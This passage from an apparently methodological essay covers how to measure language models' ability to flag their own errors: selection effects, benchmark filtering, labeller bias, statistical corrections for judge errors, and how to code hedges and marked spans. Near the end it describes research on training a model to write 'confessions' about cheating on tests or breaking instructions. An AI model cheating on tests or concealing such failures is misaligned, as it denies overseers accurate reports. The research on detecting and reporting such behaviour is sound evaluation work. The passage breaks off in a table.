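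Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Some of the 180 misses were bad luck, and on a second run the luck is not equally bad. The size of the effect depends on how much the statements differ. Let *q* be the probability that the model flags a particular false statement in one run, let *μ* be the average of *q* over the pool, and let *σ*² be its variance. Among statements the model missed on the first run, the expected share it flags on the second is

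*μ* − *σ*² / (1 − *μ*).

In the invented case, *μ* is 0.10 and *σ*² is 0.01, which gives 8.9%. If every statement had the same *q*, *σ*² would be zero and the second run would show the full 10%. The spurious gain disappears only if the model always flags certain statements and never flags the rest.

The remedy is to select items on one run and measure flagging on others. Suppose a treatment raises the probability of a flag from 0.2 to 0.4 for the statements the model sometimes flags.

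| Invented case | Selection run | New baseline run | Treatment run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 200 false statements | 20 (10%) | 20 (10%) | 40 (20%) |
| The 180 missed in the selection run | 0 (0%) | 16 (8.9%) | 32 (17.8%) |

The treatment seems to add 17.8 points on the 180 misses when compared with the selection run, but it adds 8.9 points when compared with a new baseline run. The 8.9-point gain doubles the detection rate, and the treatment also doubles the rate for the full pool.

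Testing only on misses can exaggerate a treatment's effect even when the model's output isn't random. If the model always chooses its most probable next word, it should flag almost none of the 180 misses when rerun with an identical prompt. But a treatment changes the prompt, and even a trivial rewording can change whether the model flags a borderline statement. Because every statement in the pool started out unflagged, every such change counts as a gain. Experimenters who have to use such a pool can add a third condition with an irrelevant change of wording, to see how many flags any rewording would produce.

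*Beyond the Mean* (2026) shows this pattern in real data by comparing two versions of the same model question by question. Among 454 questions on which the earlier Llama version had an accuracy of 20% or less, 163 reliably improved and none got worse. For Qwen, 81% of the questions with high initial accuracy changed, and most of those got worse. The paper describes these results as consistent with regression toward the middle, on top of real differences between versions. Questions that started at 0% accuracy could not get worse, so part of the asymmetry is unavoidable.

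A single run is a poor basis for sorting individual items. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) cites a study in which single runs missed 42% of the items that had reliably changed and marked 25% of the unchanged items as changed. A study that needs a pool of "errors the model misses" should therefore run the selection prompt several times on each item.

### Benchmarks filtered against particular models

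The questions in a published benchmark may already have been selected for being hard for certain models. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of very hard questions, contributors could submit an exact-answer question only if all the screening models, including GPT-4o and o1, got it wrong. For a multiple-choice question, all but one had to get it wrong. Later tests still show low but non-zero accuracy, partly because the models' answers vary from run to run. This is another example of regression to the mean, caused here by how the benchmark's questions were screened.

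Such a filter leaves few true statements from which to estimate false alarms, because the models used for screening get almost every remaining question wrong. It also makes comparisons between models unfair, because it removes questions that the screening models could answer but keeps others that different models can answer. *TruthfulQA* (2021) addresses this by reporting separate results for its 437 questions filtered against the largest GPT-3 model and its 380 unfiltered questions.

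Test items filtered against one model also need another check before a stronger model takes the test. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), researchers wanted legal multiple-choice questions that a model could not answer from the options alone. They kept only those on which Claude Haiku 4.5 did no better than chance without seeing the question. GPT-5.6 still answered 51.5% of them correctly from the options.

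Selecting items by properties that are fixed before any model answers cannot favour one condition through luck. Li, for example, chose harder mathematics problems by the length of the question and the number and kinds of steps in the reference solution. This selection does limit the result to problems of that kind.

### Knowing which questions are hard

A model can reach a high detection rate by flagging every answer to the kinds of question it often gets wrong, even if it can't tell which of those answers are false. Suppose the 1,000 statements in the invented example are 500 answers about geography, 40 of them false, and 500 about films, 160 of them false. A model that flags every film answer and no geography answer shows no ability to tell false from true within either topic. But when the topics are pooled, it seems to have some, because it catches 160 of the 200 false statements, and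 this detection rate of 80% is well above its false-alarm rate of 42.5% (340 of 800).

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well information of this kind predicts whether Llama 3 8B will answer a factual question correctly. They gave each question to sBERT, a very small language model that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and trained a classifier to predict Llama's success from those numbers. The classifier had no access to Llama's internal state or its answer, so any predictive success had to come from the question.

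They scored the predictions by AUROC, which is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen case from one group above a randomly chosen case from the other. The two groups here were questions Llama got right and questions it got wrong. Guessing gives 50%. Across six sets of questions, the classifier scored between 67% and 83%. The film-flagging model in the invented example would score 69%.

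Several features of the questions made this possible. Llama did better on some kinds of question than others. On Mintaka, a set of trivia questions, it answered 73% of yes-or-no questions correctly but only 40% of questions with a numerical answer. Faulty reference answers also contributed. One question in ParaRel, a set of questions about simple facts, is what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in. The only accepted answer is "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. Because the answer key omits correct answers, a classifier can learn to predict that Llama will be marked wrong on questions about fields of work.

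Seo and colleagues then subtracted the question-only score from the score of a classifier that used Llama's internal state. They take the difference as an estimate of how much of that classifier's score comes from the model's knowledge of itself. They also repeated the test on topics absent from the classifiers' training data.

| Questions | Question only | Llama's internal state | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
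| ParaRel, topics seen in training | 82.6% | 88.8% | 6.2 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 57.6% | 70.3% | 12.8 |
| Explain, topics seen in training | 69.4% | 84.7% | 15.3 |
| Explain, new topics | 61.9% | 68.6% | 6.7 |

On ParaRel, the 88.8% score depended heavily on the topics, and it fell by more than 18 points when the topics were new. On Explain, which asks for longer descriptions, the estimate of self-knowledge itself fell by more than half. The subtraction is only approximate, because AUROC scores don't add up like quantities of information and Llama may encode properties of the question that sBERT does not. The experiment also tests predictions made from internal states before the answer, so it does not measure how much a model's written flags depend on such shortcuts.

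A model trained to flag its errors on one set of questions can improve just by learning that its answers about films are usually wrong. This would also raise its score on held-out questions from the same topics. Testing the model on topics absent from the training data would give a fairer result, as would reporting detection and false-alarm rates for each topic.

Pairing removes the shortcut. If each question appears once with a true answer and once with a false one, the question carries no information about which answer is true, so a method that uses only the question scores exactly 50%. The planted sentences of Kadotani and colleagues come in such pairs, as do the questions in *Spilling the Beans*. This is an advantage of planted falsehoods, provided that the edit leaves no trace in the style or length of the text. Unprompted answers can also be paired. The experimenter asks each question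 many times and keeps those that the model answers correctly only some of the time, but this excludes the questions it always gets wrong.

### Why results from different pools disagree

Published detection scores often come from studies that differ in more than the detection method. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) found in *OpenHalDet* that earlier studies used different models, prompts and text-generation settings, and that most tested only a few kinds of task. Their benchmark tests 16 detection methods on the same answers, with the same labels and the same split between training and test data. It covers 17 datasets and four main models.

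Self-evaluation, one of the methods, prompts the model to label its own output true or false and uses the probability of "false" as a score. This resembles self-flagging, except that outsiders can't always obtain the score. The method's AUROC ranged from 50.5%, for Llama 3.1 8B on multilingual questions, to 81.9%, for Qwen3 14B on mathematics.

The choice of task even changed which method scored higher. For Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, self-evaluation scored 79.8% and perplexity, a measure of how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, scored 78.3%. On tasks that required the model to call software tools, self-evaluation scored 62.9% and perplexity 83.2%. Researchers who tested only mathematics would have chosen the method that did far worse on tool use. These figures rest on labels from a single LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, but all the methods were scored against the same labels.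 The comparison is fair mainly because the methods judged the same answers. A study of a new checking prompt can do the same by generating one set of statements and showing it to the model under both conditions.

### True statements and prevalence

A test pool needs both true and false statements to measure whether a model can tell them apart. In Li's mathematics test, GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised 82% of its errors and Claude 3 Haiku 10%, but neither model had to judge any of its correct solutions. We therefore can't tell from the published figures whether GPT-3.5 was good at finding errors or called most solutions incorrect whether or not they were. Comparing a baseline with a treatment on the same errors wouldn't settle this either.

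The true statements should resemble the false ones in topic, length and origin. If the false statements are a model's own words and the true ones come from an encyclopedia, the model can separate them by style. For unprompted errors, the model's correct answers to the same set of questions are a natural choice. They should include answers to difficult questions, because using only easy ones understates false alarms through spectrum bias.

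The experimenter can then choose the prevalence of false statements to suit the purpose of the study. The detection rate is calculated only from false statements and the false-alarm rate only from true ones, so an experimenter may include equal numbers of both to estimate both rates well, or oversample false statements when they are rare. Neither expected rate changes if the errors and the correct answers are each sampled at random. Precision does depend on prevalence, so the experimenter has to recalculate it for the prevalence that users will meet. At the 1.7% that *HalluPeer* found in real reviews, the treatment in the invented example would have a precision of 2.5% instead of 27%, which means about one flag in 40 would be correct.

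A report should give the number of true and false statements, the prevalence of false statements before any oversampling, and the rule for excluding items. Li and colleagues, for example, exclude answers in which the model abstained, so prevalence in their pool is the share of errors among the questions the model tried to answer. Excluding abstentions can raise or lower that share, depending on whether they were originally counted as errors.

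The mix of true and false statements can also affect how the model responds. When a model judges test statements one at a time, it has no direct information about how many are false, but worked examples in the prompt or in its training can influence how readily it flags. If half of those examples contain errors, the model may flag more readily than it would in ordinary use, where most statements are true. The report should therefore give the proportion of false examples as well as the proportion of false statements in the test pool.

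## Choosing the labeller and correcting for its errors

A detection rate is calculated as if the ground-truth labels were correct, so labelling mistakes change it even when the model's flags stay the same. The labels can come from an expert, other human readers, a program that measures word overlap, an LLM judge, or the tested model itself. These labellers differ in cost and in how often they are wrong. They also differ in whether they make mistakes on the same statements as the model, and these shared mistakes are harder to correct for afterwards.

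### People, judges and the tested model

Experts are most useful when no public source settles the facts. Monperrus (2026), in *MonperrusBench*, asked 29 models for a biography of himself and checked the replies from his own knowledge. He could see that a birth year of 1978 should have been 1981 and that several research groups with plausible names did not exist. But he reports eight incorrect facts for GPT-4 in the text and seven in the ranking, so even a labeller who knows the truth needs a rule for counting errors. Few researchers can find such an expert for every statement they need to label.

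Crowd workers and other non-experts cost less, but they depend on what they can look up, and those paid by the item have a reason to search quickly. Having several people label each statement helps if their mistakes are independent. In that case, three labellers who are each right 90% of the time produce a correct majority label 97% of the time. If all three believe the same popular misconception, the majority label will be wrong.

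LLM judges can label thousands of statements overnight, but their quality varies widely. Monperrus gave five of them a list of all the false claims he had found and asked which ones appeared in each biography of him. GPT-4o-mini found 34% of the false claims, and only 25% of those it reported were there. Gemini 3 Pro Preview found 88%, with a precision of 99%. Gemini had made four errors in the biography it wrote, but as a judge it only had to match the text against a human-written list. A good reference can let a model label errors that it would make itself.

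Without a reference, using the tested model as its own labeller is circular. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia and outputs that statement. The same error leads it to leave the statement unflagged when asked to check it and to answer "true" when asked to label it. The statement is then left out of the count of false statements, so the missed error never lowers the detection rate.

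In the invented example, suppose the model labels only 40 of its 200 false statements as false, including all those it flagged, and labels every true statement correctly. Its detection rate rises from 3% (6/200) to 15% (6/40) in the baseline, and from 12% (24/200) to 60% (24/40) in the treatment. If the labelling prompt were identical to the checking prompt and the model answered consistently, the rate would be 100% however many false statements the model missed. Medical researchers call this incorporation bias, because the test under study forms part of the standard used to judge it.

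A separate judge reduces the problem but may not remove it, because language models are trained on overlapping text and can repeat the same misconceptions. The judge should therefore have a reference answer or a source, and people should check a sample of its labels.

### Word overlap compared with an LLM judge

In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) used answers from two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to compare an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, with ROUGE-L, the word-overlap score that Valjakka and colleagues also tested. Their ROUGE-L cut-off of 0.3 can reject long correct answers and accept wrong ones, such as "23 episodes" when the reference is "24 episodes".

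To find out which labeller was closer to human judgement, the researchers took 200 of Mistral's answers to questions that people had typed into Google. Three volunteers, recruited from friends and acquaintances, labelled each answer independently, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.799. The paper gives only rates for the two automatic labellers, but only one set of whole-number counts fits those rates, with 70 false answers and 130 true. The counts below are calculated from these rates and totals.

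| Labeller | False answers labelled false (of 70) | True answers labelled false (of 130) | Precision | Kappa with the human labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLM judge | 67 | 24 | 0.736 | 0.723 |
| Word overlap | 67 | 100 | 0.401 | 0.142 |

Both labellers caught nearly all the false answers, but word overlap also rejected 100 of the 130 true ones. The August 2025 version of *The Illusion of Progress* twice describes word overlap as having high precision, although the table gives 0.401. The version published in November corrects only one of these statements. The table must be right, since the abstract also describes the precision as extremely low and the reconstructed counts reproduce every figure in the table.

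These figures don't estimate how either labeller performs on Mistral's answers in general, because the researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two disagreed. Based on the counts, the labellers disagreed on between 76 and 130 of the 200 answers. At least one labeller is wrong in every disagreement, so including too many disagreements makes at least one of them look less accurate than it is. To estimate performance on all the answers, a study would have to label a random sample of the agreements and another of the disagreements, then weight the results from each by that group's share of all the answers.

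*HALP* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, used a stratified sample instead. Three experts labelled 200 examples, and GPT-4 matched their consensus on 97%. An overall agreement rate does not show whether the labeller's mistakes were on true or false statements. If 20% of statements are false, a labeller could reach 97% agreement by labelling 15% of the false statements true, or about 4% of the true statements false. A model that flagged exactly the false statements would score 100% in the first case and 87% in the second. A validation study should therefore report separate error rates for false and true statements.

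Janiak and colleagues then scored a range of detection methods against both sets of labels. The table shows AUROC for four of them on the Google questions (0.5 is no better than guessing). Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies when a model answers the same question repeatedly, and eRank measures how varied the model's internal representations are.

| Detector | Mistral, overlap labels | Mistral, judge labels | Llama, overlap labels | Llama, judge labels |
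|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.825 | 0.632 |
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.834 | 0.616 |

With overlap labels, the best detector for both models was the length of the answer. Since overlap penalises long answers, a detector can predict the labels by measuring length. When the researchers duplicated sentences in Mistral's answers, adding no information, an AUROC of 0.852 rose to 0.964. With the judge's labels, semantic entropy came first for both models. Not every score fell, however. Perplexity for Llama on trivia questions rose from 0.733 to 0.789. (The paper also expresses the changes as percentage drops, but divides by the judge-based score, so the scores themselves are a safer guide.)

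The comparison shows that labelling errors can favour some methods over others. The judge's labels are imperfect too, so the new scores are not the true ones.

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that automatic measures of hallucination often failed to match human judgement across 37 language models.

The choice of labeller can reverse a comparison between two prompts. Janiak and colleagues ran each model with a plain prompt and with a prompt containing five example questions and short answers. On the Google questions, adding the examples raised Llama's accuracy from 24.2% to 28.1% under overlap labels but lowered it from 43.2% to 29.2% under the judge's labels. The examples probably brought the wording closer to the references, which raises overlap without making the answers more correct. With the examples, Llama also refused 692 questions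 instead of 139, and both labellings count refusals as errors. Excluding refusals, its accuracy under the judge's labels still falls from about 45% to 36% (calculated from the reported figures, assuming all 3,610 questions in the set were used).

Studies also treat refusals in opposite ways. *CHORD* (2026), which proposes another detector, uses a judge to identify abstentions and groups them with the correct answers. Switching rules would change the label on 19% of Llama's answers to the prompt with examples.

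### Keeping flags and conditions out of sight

A labeller who can see the model's flags may label differently because of them. A remark such as "I may be wrong about the date" draws attention to the date and suggests it is wrong. The labeller may then search longer for an error, or settle a doubtful case in favour of the flag. The labeller may also check unflagged statements more quickly and so miss more of their errors. Both tendencies raise the measured detection rate, and an LLM judge may show them too if the text it labels includes the flags.

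This bias can affect more statements when the model flags more of them, so it also exaggerates the difference between conditions. Suppose the labeller in the invented example wrongly accepts one in eight of the model's false alarms and relabels those true statements as false.

| Invented example | Baseline | Treatment | Difference (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Detection rate, labeller blind to flags | 6/200 = 3.0% | 24/200 = 12.0% | 9.0 |
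| Detection rate, labeller sees flags | 7/201 = 3.5% | 32/208 = 15.4% | 11.9 |

The false-alarm rate in the treatment also falls, from 8.0% to 7.1%, so the usual check on the detection rate looks better too. In their 1978 paper describing spectrum bias in medicine, Ransohoff and Feinstein similarly warned that a test can look more accurate than it is unless doctors interpret the test and establish the diagnosis independently.

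The simplest safeguard is to label the statements before the model checks them, so that the labeller can't see any flags. If both conditions use the same statements, one label per statement serves for both. If the model writes new answers in each condition, the experimenter should remove the flags, shuffle the answers from the two conditions together and hide which condition each came from. The condition is harder to hide when the treatment changes the writing itself, for example by adding hedges or visible reasoning. To check how well the blinding worked, the experimenter can ask labellers to guess which condition each answer came from.

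People who validate an LLM judge should not see its verdicts either. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations in computer code, labelled 138 responses without seeing the judge's output, then re-examined every disagreement with the judge. The resulting labels agreed with the judge on 94% of responses. The re-examination could only increase agreement, because nobody looked again at responses on which a person and the judge had made the same mistake. A study that re-examines disagreements should also report the agreement rate before re-examination and re-examine a random sample of the agreements.

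### Checking only the flagged statements

To save work, a team might ask people to check only the statements that the model flagged. This gives the precision but not the detection rate. In the treatment condition of the invented example, the checkers would examine 88 flagged statements, find 24 false, and correctly report a precision of 27%. To calculate the detection rate, they would also need to know how many of the 912 unflagged statements were false. The rate could be anywhere from under 3%, if all 912 were false, to 100%, if none were.

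Medical researchers call the resulting distortion verification bias. Doctors are more likely to order a biopsy or another definitive examination for patients whose first test was positive. A study that includes only the examined patients will contain too few of the cases that the first test missed. Begg and Greenes showed in 1983 how to correct for this when doctors also examine some patients with negative results.

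The same method works for flags. Suppose the team checks all 88 flagged statements and a random 100 of the 912 unflagged ones, and finds 24 false statements among the flagged and 19 among the unflagged. Adding the groups gives a detection rate of 24/43, or 56%, which is far too high because the team checked every flagged statement but only about one in nine of the others. Each unflagged statement in the sample represents 9.12 statements, so the 19 false ones represent about 173. The corrected rate is 24/(24 + 173), or 12%.

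The correction assumes that a statement's chance of being checked depended only on whether it was flagged, or on other recorded features that the analysis accounts for. Random sampling guarantees this. If the checkers chose unflagged statements that looked suspicious, the sample would contain too many errors. Small samples also give wide intervals. With 19 errors in 100, the 95% interval for the share of unflagged statements that are false runs from about 13% to 28%, so the detection rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 17%.

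An LLM judge can also introduce this bias. Monperrus suggests using one as a first filter that highlights possible errors for a person to review, but warns that the person will not see the errors the judge missed. If a study labels statements this way, the review removes the judge's false positives but leaves its false negatives in the labels.

### Correcting the counts

If a study has measured how often its labeller is wrong, it can correct for the mistakes. Let *S* be the labeller's sensitivity, the share of false statements that it labels false, and *C* its specificity, the share of true statements that it labels true. As before, *p* is the prevalence of false statements. The share of all statements that the labeller calls false is

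*L* = *pS* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *C*).

Solving for *p* gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

*p* = (*L* + *C* − 1) / (*S* + *C* − 1).

Suppose the labeller in the invented example has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. It labels 180 of the 200 false statements and 40 of the 800 true ones as false, which is 220 of 1,000, or 22%. The correction gives (0.22 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.17/0.85 = 0.20, the true prevalence.

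A perfect flagger, one that flags exactly the 200 false statements, would match only 180 of the 220 labels. Its measured detection rate would be 82%, because the 40 true statements mislabelled as false would count as misses. A model could score higher only by flagging some of those true statements. Even so, this labeller is better than many in published studies.

More generally, if the labeller's mistakes are unrelated to the flags, the measured detection rate is a weighted average of the true detection rate *D* and the true false-alarm rate *F*:

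measured detection rate = *vD* + (1 − *v*)*F*,

where *v* is the share of statements labelled false that really are false. Here *v* is 180/220, or 0.82. The rates in the invented example become 2.6% in the baseline and 11.3% in the treatment, close to the true 3% and 12%. But a treatment that raised only false alarms, from 1% to 45%, would appear to raise detection by 8 points.

The distortion is much worse when false statements are rare. At the 1.7% prevalence in *HalluPeer*'s conference reviews, the same labeller would produce about three incorrect "false" labels for every correct one, and *v* would be 0.24. The measured detection rate would then depend mostly on the false-alarm rate, and a perfect flagger would score 24%.

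The Rogan-Gladen formula corrects a prevalence, so to correct a detection rate we must apply it twice, once to the flagged statements and once to the unflagged ones. With the perfect flagger, the labeller marks 180 of the 200 flagged statements as false, a share of 0.90, which the formula corrects to 1.00. It marks 40 of the 800 unflagged statements as false, a share of 0.05, which the formula corrects to zero. The corrected detection rate is 200/(200 + 0), or 100%.

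This calculation requires *S* and *C* to be the same for flagged and unflagged statements. A judge that makes the same factual errors as the tested model violates this requirement, because the falsehoods it labels as true are the ones the model fails to flag. Researchers can check for this by having people label random samples of flagged and unflagged statements, then comparing the judge's error rates in the two groups. If the rates differ, each group needs its own correction.

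### How certain the corrected figure is

Researchers estimate *S* and *C* from a calibration set, a sample of statements that both a person and the judge have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out that evaluations with LLM judges usually report a single figure with no interval, and provide one that includes the uncertainty from the calibration set. They work with the share of correct answers. Rewritten for the share of false statements, the variance of the corrected prevalence is approximately

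[ *L*(1 − *L*)/*n* + *p*²*S*(1 − *S*)/*m*<sub>F</sub> + (1 − *p*)²*C*(1 − *C*)/*m*<sub>T</sub> ] / (*S* + *C* − 1)²,

where *n* is the number of statements in the test, and *m*<sub>F</sub> and *m*<sub>T</sub> are the numbers of false and true statements in the calibration set. The full method of Lee and colleagues also makes small adjustments for limited samples.

For the invented example, take a calibration set of 100 false and 100 true statements. The approximate 95% intervals are as follows.

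| Estimate of the prevalence | Interval |
|---|---:|
| Uncorrected labels, 1,000 statements | 22% ± 2.6 points |
| Corrected, 1,000 statements | 20% ± 5.2 points |
| Corrected, unlimited statements | 20% ± 4.3 points |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest but leaves out the judge's errors. Running the judge on more statements barely narrows the corrected interval, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels. As *S* + *C* approaches 1, the judge gets closer to guessing, the denominator approaches zero, and the corrected interval widens without limit.

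Lee and colleagues also show how to divide the human labels between true and false statements, and suggest a pilot of around ten statements of each kind to find a good division. In this example, the specificity contributes most of the uncertainty because four fifths of the statements are true. Labelling about 150 true statements and 50 false ones would narrow the interval to ±4.9 points. Using the judge's verdicts to pick the true and false statements would bring back verification bias unless the researchers weight the results.

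This correction and its interval remain valid when the calibration set has a different prevalence from the test set, provided that the judge's error rates depend only on whether a statement is true. However, the interval is for a prevalence, and a detection rate is a ratio of two corrected counts that depend on the same calibration set. An interval for the detection rate is easier to calculate by bootstrapping than with a formula. The analyst repeatedly resamples the calibration set and the test statements, recalculates the corrected detection rate each time, and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

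### One calibration for two conditions

A correction calibrated once for a judge may not be valid for every model or condition. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using multiple-choice questions with known answers. The judges read each model's reasoning, with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. On biology questions, Gemma's true accuracy was 76.6% and Qwen's was 71.8%, a difference of 4.8 points.

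The judges' labels gave the opposite result. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' results with the error rates measured on Qwen's answers widened the gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3. With a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, the gap was 11.5 points before the correction and 21.8 after.

Mistral Large, the judge, accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, which was enough to reverse the raw comparison. The shared correction then made the error larger. It uses the same *S* and *C* for both models, so it divides the raw difference between them by *S* + *C* − 1. For Qwen's answers this was 0.382, so the correction multiplied the wrong difference by about 2.6. A shared correction cannot restore the right sign if the judge is better than chance, because *S* + *C* − 1 is then positive.

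Calibrating on each model separately removed the false certainty but left an interval from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead. Fiedler got better results from PPI++, which starts from the human labels for each model's answers and uses the judge to refine the estimate. Its estimates had Gemma ahead by 13 to 15 points, about three times the true difference. No method gave a good estimate with a judge this poor on one model's answers.

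A judge's error rates can differ between a baseline and a treatment, just as they can between two models. If the treatment asks for step-by-step reasoning, its answers may be longer and contain more details and hedges, and a judge may reject more of the true ones. Suppose the model writes 1,000 new answers in each condition, and 200 are false each time. The treatment raises the detection rate from 40% to 44%, while the false-alarm rate stays at 1%. The judge's sensitivity is 0.90 in both conditions, but its specificity is 0.95 for the baseline answers and 0.80 for the treatment answers.

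| Detection rate (invented) | Baseline | Treatment |
|---|---:|---:|
| True rate | 40.0% | 44.0% |
| From the judge's raw labels | 32.9% | 23.8% |
| Corrected, calibrated on baseline answers only | 40.0% | 26.2% |
| Corrected, calibrated on each condition | 40.0% | 44.0% |

The judge wrongly labels 160 true answers false in the treatment condition and 40 in the baseline. The model rightly leaves nearly all of them unflagged, so they count as false statements it failed to flag. This makes a real gain of 4 points look like a loss of 9. Applying the same correction to both conditions fixes the baseline figure but increases the apparent loss to 14 points.

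Testing both conditions on the same statements avoids this problem. When the treatment has to produce new text, people should label a random sample from each condition, and the study should report the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each. Fiedler also recommends reporting the difference in *S* + *C* − 1 with a confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a strong reason not to share a calibration, but sharing can still give wrong results when the interval includes zero. On mathematics questions, the interval for Mistral Large included zero, and Gemma was only 0.3 points more accurate than the other model. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, and the interval for that gap excluded zero.

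## Deciding what counts as a flag

Once every statement has a ground-truth label, the experimenter has to decide whether each of the model's replies counts as a flag. A reply may give a confidence of 90%, add "possibly" to a sentence, mark a few words as doubtful, or discuss the model's own work for a page.

### Verdicts and stated probabilities

The simplest flag is a yes-or-no answer about a statement. Kadotani and colleagues asked whether a sentence contained misinformation, so "yes" was a flag, while Kumaran and colleagues asked whether an answer was correct, so "no" was a flag. If a model tends to agree with whatever a question suggests, the first wording raises both detection and false alarms, and the second lowers both. Some replies, such as "mostly correct", fit neither verdict. A program that searches for "no" and treats everything else as approval will count these as missed errors.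 They need their own category, with a count reported for each condition.

A model that judges a whole answer can also get credit for detecting an error it never located, as happened with scoring by answer in the invented example. The experimenter can prevent this by asking the model to name the error and reporting how many detections named the right one.

A stated probability counts as a flag when it falls below a cut-off, and the cut-off can affect the detection rate more than the treatment does. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Harsha and colleagues in which models' stated confidence averaged 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. When stated probabilities cluster this high, a cut-off of 50% produces few flags, and raising the cut-off slightly above 90% can add many. Suppose the model gives 6 of the 200 false statements in the invented example a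 probability of being correct below 50%, another 14 between 50% and 89%, and another 60 between 90% and 94%. The detection rate is then 3% with a cut-off of 50%, 10% with 90%, and 40% with 95%.

The prompt must also make clear what the probability refers to. "No, 90%" could mean a 90% probability that the statement is wrong or a 90% probability that it is right.

### Hedges

A hedge is a word or phrase that softens a statement, such as "I think" or "possibly". The model can hedge while it answers, so this kind of flag doesn't need a second question. Hedges are fairly easy to find. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to extract them from 13 models' answers to questions from 11 datasets. They checked 300 samples by hand and found that 97% of the extracted hedges were correct and that none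 had been missed.

Hedges are harder to interpret. "Historians think he may have been born in 1450" can be an accurate account of what historians know, in which case coding it as a flag would record a false alarm. If hedges count as flags, a model that adds "possibly" to every sentence flags all of its errors, but also all of its true statements.

Liu and Cohan tested whether hedges at least reflect a model's own confidence. To estimate its confidence in a sentence, they had the model answer the same question several more times and calculated the share of new answers that did not contradict the sentence. They averaged this share over the sentences that contained a given hedge. The averages were similar across hedges, although the models' confidence in individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1.

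For most models, the ranking of hedges by confidence was fairly stable across datasets when it included "no hedge" as an item. Without that item, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B, though it barely changed for the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B. These results favour coding each statement as hedged or unhedged over using a scale on which "perhaps" expresses more doubt than "probably". They don't show that hedged statements are more often false, because a model that makes the same mistake every time counts as confident.

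### Marked spans

A model can also mark specific words as wrong. *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a model to put tags around the erroneous parts of an answer. The tags show where the model located the error, but they seldom match the labeller's marks exactly, so the coding scheme needs a rule for partial matches.

Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, had GPT-5-mini mark unsupported passages in 6,461 texts whose errors people had already marked. The texts came from other models, so this was not self-flagging, but the counting problem is the same. They scored the marks by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. GPT-5-mini scored 0.498 when they compared the marks word by word, and 0.691 when they counted a whole sentence as flagged if any word in it was marked.

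A looser rule counts a human-marked span as found if at least one of the model's marks overlaps it. By that rule, GPT-5-mini found 75% of the 10,066 spans. The rule favours long marks, which are more likely to overlap an error. Most of the remaining 2,524 spans may not have been real misses, since GPT-5.4 classified 64% of them as mistakes in the human labels. No expert checked those classifications, so the 64% is only a rough guide.

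Clear instructions can reduce disagreement about where a span begins and ends. Under the rubric in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), human annotators must mark the shortest continuous stretch of text that contains the error, and mark separate errors separately. An experimenter can give the tested model the same instructions.

A detector that flags too much can still score well if the test contains few error-free texts. PsiloQA, one of the detectors that Huang and Lane tested, was trained on examples, 96% of which contained hallucinations, and it tended to flag too much. On a set of summaries, 91% of which contained hallucinations, it had the best sentence-level F1 of the seven methods, 0.906. On another set, in which only 3% of the words were hallucinated, it scored 0.092.

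### Separate reports

The longest kind of flag is a report the model writes about its own answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how the company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write such reports, which it calls confessions. After the model answers, the researchers use a system message to ask it to list the instructions and objectives the answer should have met, assess whether it met each one, and note any uncertainties. The evaluations covered hallucinations and other failures, such as breaking instructions and cheating on tests.

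OpenAI sorted each case into one of four outcomes, according to whether the model complied and whether it confessed. The post's headline figure, a 4.4% probability that the model fails to comply and does not confess, depends on this yes-or-no coding. A report that says "I may have broken this instruction" has to count as either a confession or not.

A follow-up post from January 2026 uses a finer scheme. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, gave a separate judge model a definition of the bad behaviour in each test and had it sort the reports into five categories:

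1. The report names an objective that the model failed because of the bad behaviour.
2. The report acknowledges the behaviour but does not say that it caused a failure.
3. The report discusses the behaviour but says the model is unsure whether it occurred.
4. The report does not mention the behaviour.
5. The report denies that the behaviour occurred.

Training mainly changed reports from "unsure" to an admitted failure when the bad behaviour had occurred. It changed little when the behaviour had not occurred, since most of those reports already denied it or didn't mention it.

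Such an improvement looks larger or smaller depending on how "unsure" is coded. The table adapts the five categories to the 200 false statements in the invented example.

| Report on a false statement (invented counts) | Baseline | Treatment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Admits a failure because of the false statement | 4 | 22 |
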